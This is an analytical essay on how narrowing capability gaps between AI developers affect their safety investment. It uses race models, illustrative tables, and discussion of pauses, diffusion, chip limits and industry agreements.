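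Whether a limit protects leading companies depends on its design. Safety requirements with a large fixed cost favour big developers. If every developer had to run a $50 million testing programme, it would take 0.5% of a $10 billion research budget but 10% of a $500 million one. A ceiling on capability, by contrast, stops the leader first, and followers can keep improving until they reach it too. A leader whose rivals are three months behind would therefore lose its entire technical lead within a few months.

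The leader might still gain commercially. Once models are equally capable, the company with the most customers and chips has an advantage that rivals can no longer overcome by building a better model. Limits could therefore protect a few large companies as a group, even though whichever one is ahead loses its technical lead.

The critics also have reason to compare the companies' statements with their lobbying. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. Audits are one of the few ways a developer can find out whether its competitors are respecting a limit. OpenAI may have objected to those particular bills, but a company that wants its rivals to accept shared limits will eventually have to accept some form of outside checking.

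### The data that nobody has yet

No study has isolated how a narrower capability gap affects a developer's spending on safety. The experiment didn't involve developers, the biologists weren't responding to a measured gap, and the AI companies' policies don't include spending figures.

A direct test would follow several developers over time and estimate an equation such as

$$S_{it} = \beta\,G_{it} + a_i + d_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

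Here *S* is company *i*'s safety investment in period *t*, for example the share of its computing power used for safety research or the number of days its staff spend testing a model. *G* is the company's lead over its closest rival, in months. *a* represents lasting differences between companies, *d* represents events that affect them all (such as a major security breach), and *ε* is everything else. If *β* is positive, companies invest more in safety when they have a longer lead.

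The main difficulty is that safety investment also changes the lead. A company that skips a month of tests releases its model a month earlier and appears further ahead. Long leads would then appear in the data alongside little testing, which could hide a real tendency to cut safety work when rivals get close.

Researchers could avoid this problem by studying models that were already in testing when a competitor unexpectedly caught up, as DeepSeek did in January 2025, and checking whether the developer shortened the remaining tests. They would need the original test plan, the actual dates, the number of testers, the computing power used and any safeguards the developer dropped. They would also need to know how close the developer believed its rivals were at the time, because managers act on that belief rather than on an index that outsiders calculate months later.

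Companies keep nearly all of this information private. An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal data could collect it, as METR did with data on the pace of Anthropic's research.

Even with complete records, researchers might need years to detect a small effect of close competition on testing time. Suppose testing times have a standard deviation of 30 days across models, and a close rival shortens them by ten days on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 140 models tested under close competition and another 140 with a comfortable lead. If five companies each release seven models a year, collecting that many would take eight years. Detecting a 30-day cut would take about 16 models in each group, or roughly one year of releases.

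## What each explanation implies for safety investment

A developer with a four-month lead can spend two months making a model safer and still release it first. With only a two-week lead, the same delay would leave it six weeks behind. A longer lead therefore gives a developer more time for safety work, though it may choose to use that time for something else.

### How much safety time a lead buys

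When there are several rivals, the budget depends on whichever would release next. Suppose rival *j* would finish an equally good model *ℓ*<sub>j</sub> months after the leader and then spend *s*<sub>j</sub> months on its own safety work. The leader stays first if its safety work takes less than

$$\min_j\,(\ell_j+s_j)$$

The table shows three illustrative cases in which the rivals do no safety work.

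| How far behind the three rivals are | Average gap | Leader's safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 and 11 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| 5, 6 and 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 1, 2 and 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |

The leader has the same amount of time for safety work in the first and last cases, although the average gap is five months smaller in the last. Companies further back can move closer to the leader without reducing that time. A rival's caution gives the leader more time. If the nearest rival in the last case spent four months on safety and the others spent none, the leader would have two months, because the second-nearest rival would then be the next to release.

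A delay reduces a developer's lead only to the extent that it slows the developer's progress. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

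Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. Lifland expects this shorter wait to matter more. Keeping to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a shorter lead is a problem only if it no longer covers the time safety work takes. Amodei suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland thinks many years are necessary. If either is right, even OpenAI's eleven-and-a-half-month lead after GPT-4 was too short to give a leader acting alone enough time. Convergence since then matters most if safety work takes between about three months and a year.

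*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts safety plans by the time available: ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company acts alone. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* recommends using most of a 1-to-12-month lead for a single pause, when AI systems are almost ready to take over AI research and can speed up safety work. The plan keeps some of the lead in reserve, and its summary warns that a takeover by misaligned AI may still be the most likely outcome.

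*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that a delay helps only if safety researchers use the time to develop protections, and that a regulator has to write the rules before knowing how productive that research will be.

### What determines the pressure to hurry

The pressure on a developer depends on how much being first is worth and how much extra speed improves its chances. Gan's model of three racing developers multiplies these two quantities. Halving either the prize's share of the industry's value or the effect of a head start on winning it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 49%. Doubling the effect of a head start raises the chance to 81%.

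Two other important factors are how long a lead lasts and whether rivals can agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. The explanations for convergence have different implications for all four factors.

### A slowing frontier

When progress slows, a delay sacrifices less capability. A two-month delay sacrifices 2.7 points if the frontier rises by 16 points a year, but only 1.3 points if it rises by 8. If the follower stays six months behind, the leader still has six months to spend on safety before the follower catches up. Being first is probably worth less, because customers are less likely to notice the difference between the leader's model and the follower's.

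Firms should also find it easier to agree on pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the parameter values used earlier, joint pacing requires a hazard of at least 0.5. If the firms' top speed falls by a quarter while safety research continues as before, that minimum falls to 0.25, because racing adds less profit. But slower progress doesn't guarantee restraint, because when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research almost keeps up with the firms' top speed.

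Companies with similar products may compete on price, which could put pressure on their safety budgets. Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion and costs of $18 billion, including $1 billion for safety. If it cuts prices by 5% and sells no more than before, its profit falls by half. Eliminating the safety budget would restore the lost profit. No study has shown that price competition makes AI developers spend less on safety. The closest evidence is that less profitable airlines had more accidents. Progress at the frontier has also sped up since 2024, so the argument applies mainly to a future slowdown.

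### Fast diffusion

If techniques spread quickly, a leading developer has little time to work on safety or profit from being first. How much it gains by moving faster depends on when its rivals start work.

Suppose a developer earns an extra $1 billion for each month in which nobody else has an equally good model. If rivals can start copying the model only when it is released, and copying takes three months, the developer earns an extra $3 billion whatever the release date. Releasing a month earlier brings that income forward by a month, which is worth only $7.5 million at a discount rate of 0.25% a month. But if a rival is working independently and will finish on a fixed date, releasing a month earlier adds a month of extra income, or $1 billion.

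The leading American companies probably develop their models mostly independently, since rivals have matched new models too quickly to have started work only after the release. Followers that rely heavily on distillation depend more on the leader. Diffusion therefore reduces the reward for speed only to the extent that rivals depend on the leader.

The same distinction affects how long a leader can safely stop. In one example from Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader, the frontier rises by 16 points a year and the follower is three months behind. If the follower's own research contributes 4 points a year, it needs five and a half months to catch a leader that has stopped. If its own research contributes 12 points a year, it needs only three and a half months. For the same lag, the leader has more time the more its follower depends on it.

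Gan's racing model has three evenly matched developers. If one slows down alone, it reduces risk by only 27 to 30% of the amount that the same limit would if it applied to all three. The model does not include diffusion, so it may understate the effect of restraint by a leader whose rivals copy its work.

### Whether safety methods spread too

Safety methods can also spread between developers, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads, but admits that being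 ahead also speeds up the whole field.

This testimony comes from an interested party, and job candidates may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Similar practices at several companies also don't prove that one caused the others. The blog post *Two Anthropics* points out that regulatory pressure on all of them could have the same effect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

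How much time and money alignment methods take probably determines which ones spread. The summary of the ai2040 roadmap predicts that competitors will use a leader's methods if these take little enough time and money, but that competitors who are racing hard will reject more demanding ones. A test that finds the same faults in half the time is therefore easier to spread than a rule that delays every model by three months.

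Even a safety method that takes few resources may do less good than it seems to. In Gan's racing model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers didn't change their speed. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

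### Shared limits on chips and power

Being first can be worth more when chips are scarce, because early income pays for the next supply of chips. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers among the possible advantages of moving first. A developer that delays could lose both sales and chips to a competitor. But moving faster gains a developer little if everyone then has to wait for the same new data centres.

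A delay in training doesn't have to leave chips idle. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an Anthropic filing that describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which it can move between research and customers. IFP, a think tank, proposes a form of pacing that uses this flexibility. Developers would have incentives to move computing power and staff from the riskiest work to customer services or safety research if automated AI research passed a danger threshold. The filing also warns that some of Anthropic's infrastructure could turn out to be poorly suited to its needs, so some chips may be hard to reassign.

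Shared suppliers also make limits easier to enforce. Reviewing earlier work, Gan notes that chip monitoring could be used to check compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Cloud companies would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, because the two can use similar experiments. A limit on total training compute would therefore be easier to check than a requirement to use a fifth of that compute for safety.

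On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which doesn't limit the speed of development. As Gan explains, they agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. In Gan's model, it could reduce risk by improving safety work, but each company would have as much reason to hurry as before.

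Rules that depend on American suppliers would have less effect on Chinese developers that use Huawei chips. In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient in frontier models. If so, the American advantage in chips might let American developers slow down for a while before Chinese competitors catch up, though Kimi K3's short lag behind the frontier is a reason to doubt this.

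### A closeness that exists mainly in the scores

If tests make rivals look closer than they are, developers may cut safety work unnecessarily. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead but believes it is only three months ahead, and its safety plan takes five months. To stay first, it drops two months of safety work that it had time to do.

Better measurement could prevent this mistake. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development as one way to make cooperation easier. But accurate information can also make a leader hurry more, as the race models showed.

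Misleading scores can also create real commercial pressure. If customers choose models by their place in a ranking, a developer can lose sales to a rival that is worse at the customers' actual work. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) similarly argues that believing in a race leads each country to invest more, and that its rival then takes that investment as proof that the race is real.

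The table compares the explanations. Entries marked "evidence" rest on measurements, those marked "model" follow from a mathematical model or example, and those marked "argument" are plausible but untested.

| Explanation | Value of being first | Gain from extra speed | How long a lead lasts | Agreement and checking | Effect on safety investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing frontier | Lower, because products are more alike (argument) | Less capability per month (model) | As long as before if the lag is unchanged (model) | Easier, because racing adds less profit (model) | Delay costs less, but price competition may squeeze budgets (argument) |
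| Fast diffusion | Lower, because rivals soon catch up (argument) | Small if rivals wait to copy a release, large if they work independently (model) | Typically about three months for OpenAI's records since 2024 (evidence) | Easier if developers publish all findings at once (model) | Little time for safety, but cheap methods can spread (argument) |
| Shared limits | Higher if early income buys scarce chips (model) | Small while everyone waits for the same supply (argument) | One to nine months among large American companies, judged by their computing power in 2025 (evidence) | Easier, because a few suppliers could help check limits (argument) | Delay may cost future chips, though current ones can serve customers (argument) |
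| Measurement | Unchanged, unless customers rely on the same scores (argument) | Less than developers believe (argument) | Possibly longer than it seems: open-weight models lag 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 on public ones (evidence) | Easier if outsiders can measure unreleased models (model) | Unnecessary cuts that better measurement could prevent (argument) |

### Does a small gap mean less safety?

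Many writers expect racing to take time and resources away from safety research, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) does. But a small gap between developers leads to safety cuts only if several other premises hold, and Anthropic's November delay is a reason to check them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down has competitive disadvantages. The delay shows that a company with close rivals may still choose to wait, but it is a single case and may have set Anthropic back only a few days, so it doesn't show that close competition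 is harmless.

**The nearest rival must be only a short time behind, whatever the gap in scores.** This premise looks fairly strong for the leading American companies. Since 2024, rivals have typically matched OpenAI's records within about three months, and a distorted scale can't explain that by itself. The premise is weaker for Chinese and open-weight developers, whose public scores may overstate their capabilities.

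**Being first must be worth a lot.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that competition undermines safety investment "when speed provides decisive advantages". Arbel and Tokson doubt that it does in AI. They argue that AI has no finish line, that knowledge leaks quickly, and that AI products have few network effects, meaning they don't become much more useful as more people use them. Askell and colleagues add that companies entering a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and often do better than the first company.

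A race without a finish line can still be intense if companies keep trying to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues expect that effort to make them hurry, especially when the gap is small. The strongest reason to value a lead is that AI might improve itself so quickly that the leader pulls away for good. Arbel and Tokson doubt this too, because technologies usually run into diminishing returns and AI would still need hardware and electricity. But a developer doesn't have to be sure of such a lead to race for it, since a 5% chance of a $10 trillion prize is worth $500 billion to a company that ignores the risks.

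**Safety work need not slow the developer down.** The computing power for it could come from customer services. This differs from the common view, which Tan describes, of safety as an "alignment tax" that takes time and computing power away from capability. In Gan's paper on the allocation of compute, a developer gives up about 11.5% of the value of its customer services during a period of rapid progress and uses the computing power for safety research, most of it early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and every capability still arrives on the same date.

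Taking computing power for safety work from customers protects the developer's technical lead but costs it revenue, and isn't always the cheapest choice. Gan also considers a frontier developer whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, this developer would lose less in the long run by taking computing power from capability research, because so little is left for customers. Other safety measures, such as delaying release, directly use up lead time. So this premise is true of some safety work but not all.

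**Other incentives to invest in safety must be too weak.** Customers care about reliability as well as intelligence. A company that uses AI to handle payments will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so competition can increase spending on this kind of safety. Unsafe products can also damage a developer's reputation or lead to lawsuits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but that frontier developers neglect research into rare catastrophes.

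These incentives are weaker when customers can't judge the danger or when the harm falls on other people. A model can be very reliable for the customer and still help a criminal attack someone else. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $500 billion could cover at most 5% of $10 trillion in damage. This is one reason Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. A small gap between developers is therefore most likely to reduce the safety work that customers don't notice, such as research into rare but catastrophic failures.

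**Developers must be unable to restrain one another.** Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier: high trust, large shared benefits, large shared losses if everyone defects, little to lose if others break an agreement, and little to gain from breaking it. Convergence makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because a developer only two weeks ahead loses first place almost immediately if a rival cheats. But it can make the fifth easier to meet, because if techniques spread quickly, the rival's advantage is also brief and it has less reason to cheat.

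The practical obstacles to an agreed slowdown are verifying it and making it legal. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees so that they can verify promises to slow down, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. He also warns that some agreements between companies would need government support because they could be legally difficult. Competition authorities usually want rivals to compete harder, not agree to slow down.
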